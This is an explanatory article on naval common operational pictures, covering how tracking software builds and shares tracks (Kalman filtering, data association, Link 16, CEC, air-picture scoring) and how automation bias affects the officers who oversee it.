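# Common operational pictures and decision support in naval command: how people oversee automated tracking

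## What a common operational picture is, and what it means for software to assist

A common operational picture (COP) is a map-like display of ships, aircraft and other objects. Several military commands share it so that they can plan and act from the same information. Most symbols on a naval COP represent tracks. A track is the software's running estimate of where one object is, how it is moving and what it is. The software builds each track from successive sensor reports and gives it a number. Each warship also has a more detailed picture of its own surroundings that updates faster, and its crew uses that one to aim weapons.

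People oversee these systems in that an officer usually decides what to do about a track. The value of that oversight depends on what the officer can see besides the track and how much the software has already determined before the officer looks.

### One aircraft, from echo to decision

A warship's crew compiles its picture and controls its weapons from the combat information centre (CIC), a compartment full of consoles that the Royal Navy calls the operations room. Job titles differ between navies and classes of ship. The Aegis combat system joins radar, tracking, identification and weapon control. On a US cruiser with Aegis, the crew handles an unknown aircraft roughly as follows.

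The aircraft first appears as a radar echo. The radar's computer automatically separates it from noise and from reflections off waves, land and weather. On older ships, an operator had to notice the blip on a screen and enter it by hand. The operator at an air-tracking console now mostly watches for the computer's mistakes, such as assigning a track number to a flock of birds.

As more echoes arrive, the software compares each new position with the one it predicted to work out which echoes come from the same object, and joins those into a track with a course, speed and height. If another ship is reporting a nearby aircraft over a data link, the software usually also decides whether the two tracks are one aircraft or two, which navies call correlation. The tactical information coordinator, who manages the tracks the ship exchanges with others, corrects the visible errors.

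The identification supervisor then has to identify the aircraft. The ship sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A missing reply is weak evidence, since a friendly transponder can fail. So the supervisor also compares the track with known air routes and flight schedules, asks the electronic warfare operator whether the aircraft is emitting a recognisable radar signal, and has someone call it on the distress frequencies. The software runs the IFF queries and attaches the answers to tracks. It can also apply rules the crew has set in advance to propose or assign a label: friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile, unknown, or, if nobody has evaluated the track yet, pending.

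The anti-air warfare coordinator assesses the threat from an aircraft by judging whether it is in a position to attack and whether it is behaving as if it intends to. The software calculates how close the aircraft will pass and when it will come within range, and can rank it against every other track. Intent is much harder to calculate, because an aircraft on a steady course towards the ship could be attacking or could be an airliner whose route passes overhead.

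The decision to engage belongs to the captain, or to the tactical action officer, whom the captain authorises to fight the ship when the captain is absent. The software recommends a weapon, computes the firing solution and guides the missile after launch. In some Aegis settings it can also fire without a further human step. In a group of ships, someone else may hold the authority to engage. NATO's *AJP-3.1*, the alliance's 2025 doctrine for maritime operations, describes command by veto, in which a subordinate carries out a delegated mission without delay while keeping the commander informed, and the commander may stop any particular action. Because the action goes ahead unless the commander objects, a commander who doubts the picture has to say so before the missile is launched.

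All of this may have to happen within a few minutes, because an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 40 nautical miles in just over five minutes.

### The picture that headquarters share

The common operational picture (COP) grew out of an ambition to give commanders far from the fighting a good view of it. In 1992 the US Joint Staff published a concept called C4I for the Warrior (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence), which called for a "fused, real-time, true representation of the battlespace". The Department of Defense built the Global Command and Control System in response. Hager (1997), in *Current and Future Efforts to Vary the Level of Detail*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that the system fell well short of the ambition. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each kept tracks in their own databases, and nobody combined them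 below the level of the regional commander. The combined tracks went up to the national command centre, but they went back down only where someone had set up a direct link. Hager thought the Navy was better off because it had a common picture at all its own levels of command.

Definitions of a common operational picture (COP) differ on what is common. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), an instruction since superseded, gave two definitions under one heading. One, taken from the US joint dictionary, calls the COP "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". The other describes a database of objects that each user contributes to and filters by role and area, so two officers with different filters do not have an identical display. The *COP* entry in Militerm, an Estonian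 defence terminology database, was last revised in July 2023 and still carries the "single identical display" wording, beside another definition in which the picture is tailored to the user's requirements and only the data are common.

*C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (National Research Council, 2006) argues firmly for common data. Engineers can process the same radar data to minimise false alarms or to display every attacker that might get through the defences. The two pictures will differ, and neither is simply the correct one, because each reflects a choice, made long before the engagement, about which kind of mistake to favour. The report therefore recommends giving users access to the data both before and after processing. The Joint Chiefs had a more modest remedy for the related problem of filters. The sites that compile the picture were to share their filtered information with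 the main recipients, so that the recipients would understand what filtering had done.

NATO navies use the term "recognised maritime picture". "Recognised" means that a responsible authority has evaluated and identified the contacts in the picture. The lexicon of NATO's maritime doctrine has no entry for the term, but the doctrine makes clear who is responsible for the picture. In a maritime headquarters, the current operations cell, which manages the execution of plans, maintains its situational awareness by controlling the quality of the picture during production. The US Navy's equivalent headquarters is the maritime operations centre (MOC), ashore or afloat, which directs many units over a wide area.

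The practical difference between the ship's picture and the headquarters picture is the age of the data. A warship's own radar refreshes a track within seconds, so the track is good enough to direct a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly distinguished a tactical display, which shows where forces are now, in real or near real time, from the COP, which merges selected tracks with intelligence, logistics, weather and plans. They called data real-time if only transmission had delayed them, near-real-time if automatic processing had also delayed them, and non-real-time if they were any older. Users were to read a non-real-time track as a last reported position, with the object somewhere "in the general vicinity". The Joint Chiefs' *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) later set separate rules for the task force's tactical picture, which supports the wider COP.

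Their desired limits on the age of a track show how loose the headquarters picture could be:

| Label | Air | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Assumed friend | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| Neutral or unknown | 3 minutes | 6 hours |
| Suspect or hostile | 3 minutes | 24 hours |

An airliner at 450 knots flies more than 22 nautical miles in three minutes, and a warship at 20 knots can be 480 nautical miles from its displayed position after 24 hours. The long allowance for hostile ships is presumably there because they are seldom reported and a headquarters would lose a lot by dropping the track. As a result, the ships a commander most wants to find may have the most outdated positions on the map. Unless the display marks a track's age, one that is ten hours old looks the same as one that is ten seconds old. The Joint Chiefs left it to track managers to know how old the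 displayed tracks were and to tell the commander.

They also restricted who could correct the picture. Only the authority that reported a track could delete it or merge it with another, though the theatre's track manager and certain designated sites could override this if they had sufficient evidence of an error. The rule is sensible, because real tracks would soon be lost if anyone could delete them. But an officer elsewhere who suspects that two symbols represent the same ship usually cannot merge them.

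A warship carries both kinds of picture, so the distinction is not between ship and shore. In the mid-2000s the Navy had its version of the Global Command and Control System on about 325 ships and submarines, according to a National Research Council committee, and was the only service to use its version for tactical purposes. One organisation bought the command systems and another bought most of the combat systems, a division the committee thought somewhat arbitrary. Tracks from a combat system such as Aegis could conflict with tracks from a command system, and the two organisations were studying whether the same track-management software could serve both. The committee also reported that users of the air picture had encountered missing tracks, several tracks for one object, track numbers that swapped between objects, and wrong identities, in real operations as well as exercises. It complained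 that sensors left gaps in the surface picture and that people still assembled the inputs by hand.

### What "assisted" leaves to the person

Systems of this kind are examples of assisted intelligence, in which software gathers, sorts or recommends and a person decides. The term belongs to a three-part classification that seems to come from business consulting. The consultancy PwC was using the classification by 2017, in *Sizing the Prize*, where assisted intelligence helps people do tasks faster and better, augmented intelligence helps them make better decisions, and autonomous intelligence decides without them. No navy appears to use the classification in published doctrine. It is not in the lexicon of NATO's maritime doctrine or the glossary of the Joint Chiefs' 2008 instruction.

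These categories are also not much help in a CIC, because software that joins echoes into tracks fits two of them. It does a task faster, and it also shapes a decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that debates about "military AI" go wrong because the label covers very different systems, and a criticism of one often fails to apply to another. By its account, decision support alone includes building a coherent operational picture from scattered data and generating and ranking courses of action, though a crew could have either without the other.

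Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a more precise scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided what automation can do into four functions:

1. Information acquisition: sensing and registering data. For the unknown aircraft, this is the radar search and the detection of the echo.
2. Information analysis: drawing inferences from the data. Tracking, correlation and the prediction of where the aircraft will be in two minutes belong here, along with much of identification.
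3. Decision selection: choosing among possible actions, such as warning the aircraft, watching it or firing.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the choice, which here means launching and guiding the missile.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For decision selection, the paper used a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the computer gives no help, and at the highest it decides and acts without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.

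When we apply the scheme to the aircraft, acquisition and analysis are almost wholly automatic. Decision selection stays with the tactical action officer, and implementation is automatic again once the officer has given the order. A human being decided to fire, but the position, speed, height and track number all came from software, and quite possibly the identity did too. The word "assisted" doesn't show that software had mostly settled the information the officer used to decide.

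The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), classifies a weapon system as semi-autonomous even if it acquires, tracks, identifies and prioritises potential targets by itself, as long as an operator selects the target.

There is a good case for automating so much of the analysis, because no team could join the echoes from hundreds of objects by hand at the speed a missile defence needs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked manual entry as the least preferred way to update the picture, because it takes a lot of labour and usually arrives late. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more cautious about automating high-risk decisions than about automating the analysis beneath them, but they accepted automated analysis only if it was reliable. When the analysis is nearly always right, leaving the decision to a person is a real safeguard, because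 the person adds context, a sense of intent and legal judgement that the software lacks. But the person can add little when the analysis is wrong and the display conceals the error.

### Knowing the situation, and trusting the display

Psychologists use "situation awareness" to mean a state of the person, though military writers often treat it as something a display delivers. Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. An officer can read every symbol correctly and still misjudge what the aircraft is about to do. People can also share a clear, confident understanding of a situation that does not exist. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed faster decisions through shared awareness as a benefit of the COP, but shared awareness speeds decisions whether the picture is true or false.

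Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, described it as using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert. For example, the watch misses an aircraft's turn towards the ship because the software did not flag it, although the radar plot shows it plainly. In an error of commission, a person acts on what the automation indicates although other evidence contradicts it. For example, the team treats an aircraft labelled "suspect" as a threat although it is flying at airliner speed along a published air route. Wood and colleagues report that one of the more common objections to decision support systems is the fear that they will make such biases worse.

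The charge of automation bias is easy to make after an accident, and it needs some care. Following a system that is usually right is reasonable. An officer who acts on a wrong track when nothing in the room contradicted it has made an error, but the fault lies upstream, and telling officers to be more sceptical would not have helped. Bias enters only when the contrary evidence was there to find. Any incident, experiment or new system therefore raises four questions, which have to come in this order:

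1. What had the software settled before anyone looked? This covers the joining of echoes, correlation, and any identity that it assigned by rule.
2. What did the display show? A doubt that the software calculated and the screen left out was of no use to the crew.
3. What independent evidence did the crew have? A lookout's sighting counts, as does a radio reply or a sensor whose data had not gone through the same processing. Another ship's display may not count, since it can be showing the same track from the same source.
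4. Did they have the time, and a reason, to use it? A headquarters may have hours in which to check a ship's position and no hint that the position is wrong. A CIC crew may have strong doubts about an aircraft and ninety seconds in which to resolve them.

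## How software turns sensor reports into tracks that many ships share

Most of what a naval display shows comes from one short calculation, which a warship's computers repeat every few seconds for each object in range. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes radar echoes as anonymous because, to a first approximation, they look alike whichever aircraft reflected them. This makes the calculation harder, because tracking software has to group echoes mainly by position. It compares each new position with a track built from its own earlier groupings, so a wrong grouping on one radar sweep makes another more likely on the next.

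### One aircraft along a line

This example uses only an airliner's distance from the ship. A working tracker estimates six numbers (position and velocity in three dimensions), or nine if it also estimates acceleration, but distance alone is enough to show every step.

The tracker first uses its last estimate of the airliner's range and speed to predict the range at the time of the radar's next measurement. The prediction is 20.0 km, with a standard deviation of 0.3 km, which measures the likely size of the error. If errors follow a bell curve, the true range lies within one standard deviation of the prediction about two times in three, and within 2.6 standard deviations about 99 times in 100. The prediction is less certain than the last estimate because the airliner may have turned or slowed since the last report. Suppose the last estimate had a standard deviation of 0.24 km, and the tracker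 allows a standard deviation of 0.18 km for undetected changes of motion. The squares of the standard deviations of independent errors add, so the prediction has a standard deviation of √(0.24² + 0.18²) = 0.30 km.

The radar now reports an echo at 20.6 km, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 0.4 km. The echo is 0.6 km from the track's predicted range. To decide whether the echo could belong to the track, the tracker divides this gap by the combined standard deviation of the prediction and measurement errors, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 km. Squaring the result gives the squared normalised distance, (0.6 / 0.5)² = 1.44. For an echo that really comes from the airliner, this number is below 6.63 on 99% of sweeps, so a tracker with a 99% gate accepts anything below 6.63 as a candidate and ignores the rest. Here the gate runs from about 18.7 km to 21.3 km.

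Bath describes a similar test geometrically. One region of uncertainty surrounds the prediction, another surrounds the measurement, and the echo becomes a candidate if the two overlap. The region around the prediction includes an extra allowance for lag, the error that builds up when an aircraft turns while the software assumes it is flying straight.

If the echo at 20.6 km is the only candidate, the tracker takes a weighted average of prediction and measurement. The weight on the measurement is the gain:

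- gain = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36
- new estimate = 20.0 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 20.216 km
- new standard deviation = √((1 − 0.36) × 0.09) = 0.24 km

This method is called a Kalman filter, after Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960. The new estimate is more precise than either the prediction or the measurement. Its standard deviation is again 0.24 km, as it was one sweep earlier, because each measurement of the airliner's position removes as much uncertainty as has built up since the previous one.

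The formula for the new standard deviation does not contain the measured range. The tracker would also have calculated a standard deviation of 0.24 km if the echo had been at 19.8 km, or had come from a flock of birds inside the gate. The figure is correct if the echo came from the airliner, but it does not show whether that is the case.

### A second aircraft inside the gate

Suppose a fighter is flying near the airliner, and on the same sweep the radar also reports the fighter's echo at 19.8 km. Both echoes fall inside the gate:

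| Echo | Distance from prediction | Squared normalised distance | Estimate if the tracker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 20.6 km | 0.6 km | 1.44 | 20.216 km |
| Fighter, 19.8 km | 0.2 km | 0.16 | 19.928 km |

The simplest rule, nearest-neighbour association, uses the closer echo, which here is the fighter's. This moves the airliner's track to 19.93 km, still with a standard deviation of 0.24 km. If both aircraft hold their range until the next sweep, the fighter's echo will be 0.13 km from the track and the airliner's 0.67 km, so the tracker will use the fighter's echo again, by a wider margin, and the airliner's track will keep following the fighter.

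When a track moves from an airliner to a fighter, its label moves too. If an operator had marked the track "neutral" after checking the airliner's route, the display now shows the fighter as neutral. The airliner's unused echoes start a new track with no label or history. Engineers call it a track swap when two tracks exchange aircraft completely, and Bath describes the worst case. A crew assesses one track as hostile and the other as friendly, and then the streams of echoes swap. A missile fired at the track marked hostile flies to the friendly aircraft, and nobody fires at the hostile aircraft because its track is marked friendly.

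Designers could make swaps rarer by accepting only echoes very close to the prediction. But a 90% gate, for example, which cuts off at 2.71, rejects one correct echo in ten, and rejected echoes can start a second track on the same aircraft. Bath considers such dual tracks less serious than swaps but still harmful. Operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is present, and they lose confidence in a picture that shows two. A ship may also fire two salvos when one would be enough.

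It helps to consider all the tracks together. Suppose the software already holds a track on the fighter, which it predicts at 19.5 km with the same uncertainties. The correct matching gives squared distances of 1.44 for the airliner and 0.36 for the fighter, a total of 1.80. The swapped matching gives 0.16 and 4.84, a total of 5.00. Matching the airliner's track alone would pick the wrong echo, but choosing the lowest total picks the right one. This improvement requires the fighter to have its own track, which a fighter that has just emerged from behind a mountain does not have.

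Choosing the lowest total still commits the tracker to a single matching. Joint probabilistic data association instead turns the totals into probabilities. In the example, if we leave aside missed detections and false echoes, the correct matching gets about 83% and the swapped one 17%. The tracker then updates the airliner's track with a blend of the two echoes, weighted by those probabilities, which moves it to 20.17 km. The track's standard deviation is 0.26 km, which includes some of the doubt about the matching. A known weakness of the method is that when two aircraft stay close together for long, the blending can draw both tracks towards a point between them, where there is no aircraft.

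Multiple-hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid published in its classic form in 1979, delays the choice of which echo belongs to which aircraft. The software keeps both matchings as separate branches, predicts each one forward, and uses later echoes to raise or lower their probabilities. If the aircraft separate, the wrong branch soon fits badly. Two possibilities per sweep make 1,024 branches after ten sweeps, so the software has to discard improbable ones as it goes, and it cannot recover the true branch after discarding it. A display generally has room for only the leading branch, so when another branch overtakes it, a symbol can jump or change its history after one of the crew has already acted on it.

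Neither method can separate aircraft that appear on radar as one echo. Data-link rules allow for this with a formation track, a single track that represents several aircraft and includes a count of them.

### Starting a track and letting it go

An echo that fits no existing track might be a new aircraft or a wave, so trackers display it only after they receive more evidence. Designers also set how much evidence is required, long before an engagement.

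If a radar picked up 1,000 false echoes on each sweep, and each had a 1% chance of being followed by another in the right place on the next sweep, starting a track after two echoes in a row would add about ten false tracks to the display per sweep. Requiring three in a row would cut that to about one every ten sweeps. But a radar that detects a real aircraft on 80% of sweeps gets three in a row only about half the time. Requiring three echoes in any five sweeps catches 94% of such aircraft, but it also creates more false tracks and means a longer wait.

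If the aircraft flies behind a hill or fades from the radar, the tracker coasts the track, meaning it keeps predicting the aircraft's position without new reports. Each prediction adds uncertainty and widens the gate. With the allowance above, the gate extends 1.3 km either side of the prediction after a normal sweep and 1.9 km after nine missed reports. It would widen faster if the calculation included uncertainty about speed. A coasting track is therefore less accurate and more likely to pick up an echo from another object. The software deletes the track after a set number of missed reports.

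Gertz (1977), which documents a tracker that used transponder replies, already treated coasted tracks, false tracks and code swaps as separate problems. If an aircraft reappears after its track is deleted, it gets a new track number. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US standard for scoring air pictures, notes that anything the crew had attached to the old number may be lost.

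### How the identity gets onto the track

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is separate from the radar, though the two antennas usually turn together. The ship transmits a coded query at 1,030 MHz, and the aircraft's transponder replies at 1,090 MHz. The delay gives the range, and the antenna's direction gives the bearing.

How much a reply proves about identity depends on the mode. Civil aircraft reply with a four-digit code that air traffic control assigns, and usually with their altitude. The code helps match an aircraft to a flight plan but proves little, because any pilot can enter any code. Encrypted military modes provide much stronger evidence because a transponder needs the current key to give a valid reply, but they can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly.

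The software also uses position to match each reply to a track, as it does with echoes. An interrogator beam two degrees wide spans about 3.5 km at a range of 100 km. If two aircraft are within that width and at nearly the same range, their replies can overlap, or the software can assign one aircraft's reply to the other's track. A genuine friendly reply can therefore cause the software to label the wrong aircraft as friendly.

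Ships have a rough counterpart in the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which a ship broadcasts its identity and position by radio. However, AIS is not encrypted, and outsiders can falsify its broadcasts.

### What Link 16 sends, and who sends it

Link 16 is the tactical data link on which US and allied ships and aircraft exchange tracks. It divides time into 12-second frames of 1,536 slots, and planners assign each participant slots in advance for each purpose, such as surveillance or fighter control. No central station has to run the network, so it survives the loss of any one ship. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) projected that the number of equipped platforms would approach 5,000 by 2015. The radios need a line of sight or a relay. They share a frequency band with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and leave gaps around the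 two IFF frequencies to avoid interfering with them.

Each track on the link has a number that all participants use to refer to the aircraft. Link 11, an older system, used four octal digits, which allow about 4,000 numbers; Link 16 uses five characters, which allow more than 500,000. The number belongs to the track rather than to the aircraft, and a network can later reassign it to another track. An officer who asks about a number may then get an answer about the wrong aircraft, as seems to have happened aboard USS Vincennes in 1988.

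If five ships reported the same airliner, the display would show five copies of it. Link 16 prevents this with reporting responsibility, under which only the unit with the best track transmits it. Each track has a track quality from 0 to 15, where 0 marks a track that is not in real time. When a ship receives another ship's report, its software compares the report with its own tracks. If the report matches one of them and has a higher track quality, the ship does not transmit its own track and uses the shared track number. It takes over reporting when its own track quality is higher by a set margin, or when the other ship stops reporting.

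Link 16 uses a method that Bath calls track selection, which reduces all the information about a track's errors to a single coarse index. By Bath's count, a full description of a track and its errors takes 33 numbers: 6 for position and velocity, 21 for the uncertainties and the relations between them, and 6 for lag. Sending less data helps on a crowded radio network, but the receiving ship can no longer tell in which direction the track is imprecise. The error can be much larger in one direction than another, because radar measures range far more accurately than angle. Bath gives 20 feet (about 6 metres) as an easily achievable range accuracy, while an angular error of a tenth of a degree at 100 km amounts to about 175 metres.

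This arrangement also means that another ship's display may not be an independent check. Four ships that show a neutral track in the same place may all be relying on the radar of the one ship that reports it, unless one of them checks its own local track.

Delay adds to the uncertainty of a shared track. Bath gives the example of a radar that measures every 2 seconds and a link that can update each track only every 12 seconds. A user may then have to extrapolate for up to 14 seconds instead of 2, which makes the region of uncertainty about three times as wide if the measurement is rather inaccurate and five times as wide if it is very accurate. Lost messages have a similar effect. Bath thought a network should lose no more than about 0.1% to 1% of its messages to keep the radios from limiting the tracking, and he judged that many military systems in 2002 did not meet this standard.

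People oversee the exchange. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014) assigns track problems to a joint track data coordinator, who finds conflicting tracks and helps the units resolve them. The manual attributes such conflicts to systems that do not interoperate, differences in how systems implement the messages, and operator error.

Link 16 provides a much better source of identity, because every participant regularly transmits its own position and identity over the encrypted network. This removes most of the guesswork about a friendly aircraft, since the aircraft's own navigation system supplies the position. But the aircraft's terminal has to work, the message has to arrive, and the ship's software has to match it with the right radar track. USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 in 2024 after failures in both the link and IFF.

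### Sharing measurements through CEC

In the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), ships exchange the radar measurements themselves, and each ship's computer runs the same calculation on the combined data. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes the network as connecting sensors "at the radar return level" and reports that a ship can launch a weapon at a target its own radar cannot detect.

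Combining measurements rather than finished tracks helps most against aircraft that turn. Suppose two radars each look every 2 seconds, alternating, so that a tracker combining their measurements gets one every second. During a 2 g turn, an aircraft departs from a straight line by about 39 metres in 2 seconds but only 10 metres in 1 second, since the distance grows with the square of the time. If each ship runs its own tracker and they average the tracks afterwards, each tracker still gets a measurement only every 2 seconds and lags in the turn. Averaging reduces the random error but not this lag. Bath gives the same factor of four for lag, and a factor of two for the variance of the random error. For an object that cannot manoeuvre, such as a piece of a ballistic missile in space, he finds the two methods about equally good.

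Sharing measurements also fills gaps. When an aircraft fades from one ship's radar, another ship's radar may still detect it, so the track seldom has to coast. An early-warning aircraft whose radar updates slowly has a wide gate, so it may well pick up the wrong echo. If it can match its echoes with a track that also includes measurements from a ship's faster-updating radar, the chance of a swap falls by a factor of ten or more, according to Bath. Two ships that view an aircraft from different directions can combine their accurate range measurements, which can reduce the region of uncertainty by a factor of ten.

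These results come from simplified models, and Bath was not neutral, because he had led the group that developed CEC's algorithms for sensor netting. Still, his reasons are mostly geometric and would hold regardless of who gave them. The main condition, he says, is that the ships must first remove the systematic errors between their radars. Where they can't, and the aircraft is not fading, he prefers letting each radar build its own track and correlating the tracks afterwards.

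All CEC units run the same software on the same measurements, so they should arrive at the same picture, including any wrong associations. A crew therefore cannot use a second ship's CEC track to check the first.

### When one aircraft becomes two

Unlike the random errors in the example, a systematic error, or bias, does not shrink with more measurements. If a ship's heading reference is wrong by one degree, every aircraft it reports at 100 km will appear 1.7 km to one side.

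This can cause correlation to fail. For example, two ships might track the same airliner, each calculating a standard deviation of 0.24 km for its track. The expected difference between the tracks is √(0.24² + 0.24²) = 0.34 km, so a 99% gate allows them to differ by about 0.87 km. If they actually differ by 1.7 km, the software treats them as two aircraft, and both ships transmit their tracks. More accurate radars would make this problem worse by narrowing the gate.

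Naval engineers call the alignment of ships to a common grid "gridlock". The software takes tracks that two ships both hold, measures the average offset between them and subtracts it. It must match the tracks before it can measure the offset, but it also needs the offset to match them. This problem is manageable with a few well-separated aircraft but not with a dense formation, because an offset that is wrong by the spacing between aircraft can fit almost as well as the correct one.

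Widening the gate until the duplicates disappear would merge separate aircraft, so one symbol would stand for both an airliner and the fighter beside it.

Incompatible networks can also produce duplicate tracks. In 2006 the National Research Council attributed the lack of a single air picture to poor interoperability among CEC, Link 11, Link 16 and other data links.

### Counting the same evidence twice

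If two estimates of the same range have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.24 km, combining them correctly reduces the standard deviation to 0.24 / √2 = 0.17 km. This formula does not apply if the errors are correlated.

Suppose ship A sends its estimate of 20.216 km to ship B, which stores it and passes it on under another heading. The estimate returns to ship A by a different route, and ship A's software treats it as independent and combines it with the original. The range stays at 20.216 km because the two copies are identical, but the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.17 km, even though nobody has measured the airliner again. If the combined estimate makes the same trip, the standard deviation falls to 0.12 km.

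A falsely precise track is harder to correct. At the next sweep the gain drops from 0.36 to 0.28, so a new measurement moves the estimate less than it should. The gate also narrows slightly, and after several rounds the tracker can begin to reject correct echoes from an aircraft that has turned. People can become overconfident in a similar way when three colleagues repeat the same rumour, but they may remember who heard it from whom.

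Reporting responsibility prevents much of this double counting on Link 16 because only one unit reports each track. Systems that combine tracks need another remedy, such as sending estimates that are each based on a separate batch of measurements, so that no measurement is counted twice. This method requires careful bookkeeping across the whole network.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, does without the bookkeeping. It combines two estimates so that the result is safe however much evidence they share. For variances P₁ and P₂ (the squares of the standard deviations), the combined variance P follows from

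1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to make P as small as possible. The ordinary formula for independent estimates is the same without the weights: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. With the estimate and its copy, both variances are 0.0576. The weights add up to one, so P is also 0.0576 whatever w is, and the standard deviation stays at 0.24 km.

Along a single line, covariance intersection can never do better than the more precise of the two estimates, but it becomes useful in two dimensions. Suppose ship A's estimate of an aircraft's position is accurate to 0.1 km north-south and 1 km east-west, and ship B's, taken from the side, is the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 0.14 km in both directions, while treating the estimates as independent would give 0.10 km. Covariance intersection therefore loses some precision if the estimates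 are independent, but avoids overstating the precision if they are not.

The guarantee holds only if each ship's stated uncertainty is accurate. If a track switches from one aircraft to another by mistake, its stated uncertainty stays at 0.24 km, and that figure also leaves out heading error. Reports from older tactical sensors often reach the network with incomplete error information or none, which limits the method's usefulness.

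### Minotaur and unlike sensors

Matching reports becomes harder when the sensors measure different things. A patrol aircraft looking for ships may have a radar echo that gives a good position but no identity, a radio emission that gives a good clue to identity but only a bearing, and a camera picture that identifies a ship conclusively but covers only one ship at a time.

*Delivering Decisive Understanding to the Commander* (Anderson, 2016) describes the US Navy's Minotaur software, which takes data from sea-search radars, electromagnetic sensors, video cameras and other sources, correlates them to a common track, keeps the track's history and exports the result to tactical networks. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed Minotaur over many years, and the government owns it.

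Captain Jeffrey Czerewko, who directed the Navy's Battlespace Awareness Division, told an exhibition audience that Minotaur could let one operator do the work of three. He was also putting it on as many platforms as he could, and Anderson gives no trial results to support the figure. The figure is believable as an estimate of labour, since matching contacts by hand is slow, but it leaves out the error rate. The three operators were presumably also comparing their sensors, and one of them would have noticed if the radar and the camera disagreed. A single operator might miss that disagreement, depending on how Minotaur displays a poor match.

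### Scoring the whole picture

In the early 2000s, the US services set out to assess air pictures as part of the Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) programme, which sought to give every unit the same, correct set of tracks. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force defined eight measures, three of them for identification. The eight measures compare the tracks a unit could display with the aircraft actually present.

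Suppose ten aircraft are in the area. A ship tracks nine of them but displays eleven tracks, because one aircraft has two tracks and another track matches no real aircraft. Of the nine tracked aircraft, the ship has identified six correctly and one wrongly, has not identified one, and has given one aircraft two conflicting labels.

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with a track, out of all aircraft | 9 of 10, or 90% |
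| Clarity: ambiguity | Tracks on real aircraft, per tracked aircraft | 10 / 9, or 1.11 |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | Tracks on nothing, out of all tracks | 1 of 11, or 9% |
| Identification completeness | Tracked aircraft with some identity | 8 of 9, or 89% |
| Identification correctness | Tracked aircraft with only correct labels | 6 of 9, or 67% |
| Identification clarity | Tracked aircraft with contradictory labels | 1 of 9, or 11% |

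Although eleven symbols for ten aircraft seems nearly right, one aircraft is missing and two symbols are surplus. The same count could also result from two spurious tracks and no duplicates, in which case the ambiguity would be a perfect 1.00 and the share of spurious tracks 18%. The distinction helps engineers find the fault, since duplicates point to alignment or correlation, and spurious tracks to the radar's threshold or the rule for starting tracks.

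Continuity has two measures. The first is the rate at which an aircraft's track number changes. For example, an aircraft that the ship tracks for 30 minutes under four successive numbers has had three changes, or six an hour. The second is the longest unbroken stretch under one number, as a share of the flight. A swap counts as a change because each aircraft gets the other's number, but the display shows the same two numbers as before, with each symbol now over the wrong aircraft.

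Kinematic accuracy is the root-mean-square error in position and velocity. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If nine tracks are 0.1 km from their aircraft and the tenth is 3 km away, the score is 0.95 km, which is not close to the error of any single track.

Commonality measures how far the units' pictures agree. It is the share of tracks that all units hold with the same number, the same identity and nearly the same position, though the default tolerance in altitude was a generous 20,000 feet. If two ships between them hold ten tracks and agree on seven, commonality is 70%, and it generally falls as more units join. It doesn't measure whether the tracks are correct, so two ships improve their score if they both label an airliner hostile under the same number. Slides by Fairbairn (2006) list completeness, clarity, continuity and the first two identification measures as approved requirements,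 and commonality, accuracy and identification clarity only as measures of performance. Ranking commonality below the requirements seems right, but it is less obviously right for identification clarity, which concerns contradictory labels.

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force did not score timeliness separately, reasoning that late data would already reduce completeness, clarity and accuracy. It hoped to link the scores to combat results, such as fewer attacks on friendly forces, but left that to further modelling. The measures are still used outside the programme. For example, Stone Soup, a software library for building and testing trackers, includes code for several of them.

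Scoring a shared picture for completeness or spurious tracks requires a record of where the aircraft actually were. Test ranges record this with instruments, and simulations generate the positions themselves. Even in live exercises, airline traffic that the exercise didn't control made it hard to tell whether a track was spurious. A crew at sea can compare its picture with another ship's or watch for track numbers that keep changing, but it has no completeness score to check before firing.

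### What the symbol leaves out

The airliner's symbol on the display leaves out much of what the software calculated, including how long ago a sensor last reported the aircraft. Display software moves symbols forward between reports to keep them from jerking across the screen, so a track that has coasted for half a minute without a new report can move as smoothly as one the radar detected a second ago.

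The standard deviation is missing too, but this usually matters less than it sounds. On a screen 40 cm wide that covers 200 km, 0.24 km is about half a millimetre, so an ellipse around every symbol would add clutter and show almost nothing. An ellipse calculated after nearest-neighbour association would also leave out the uncertainty that could get an airliner shot down, which is whether the echoes came from the airliner at all.

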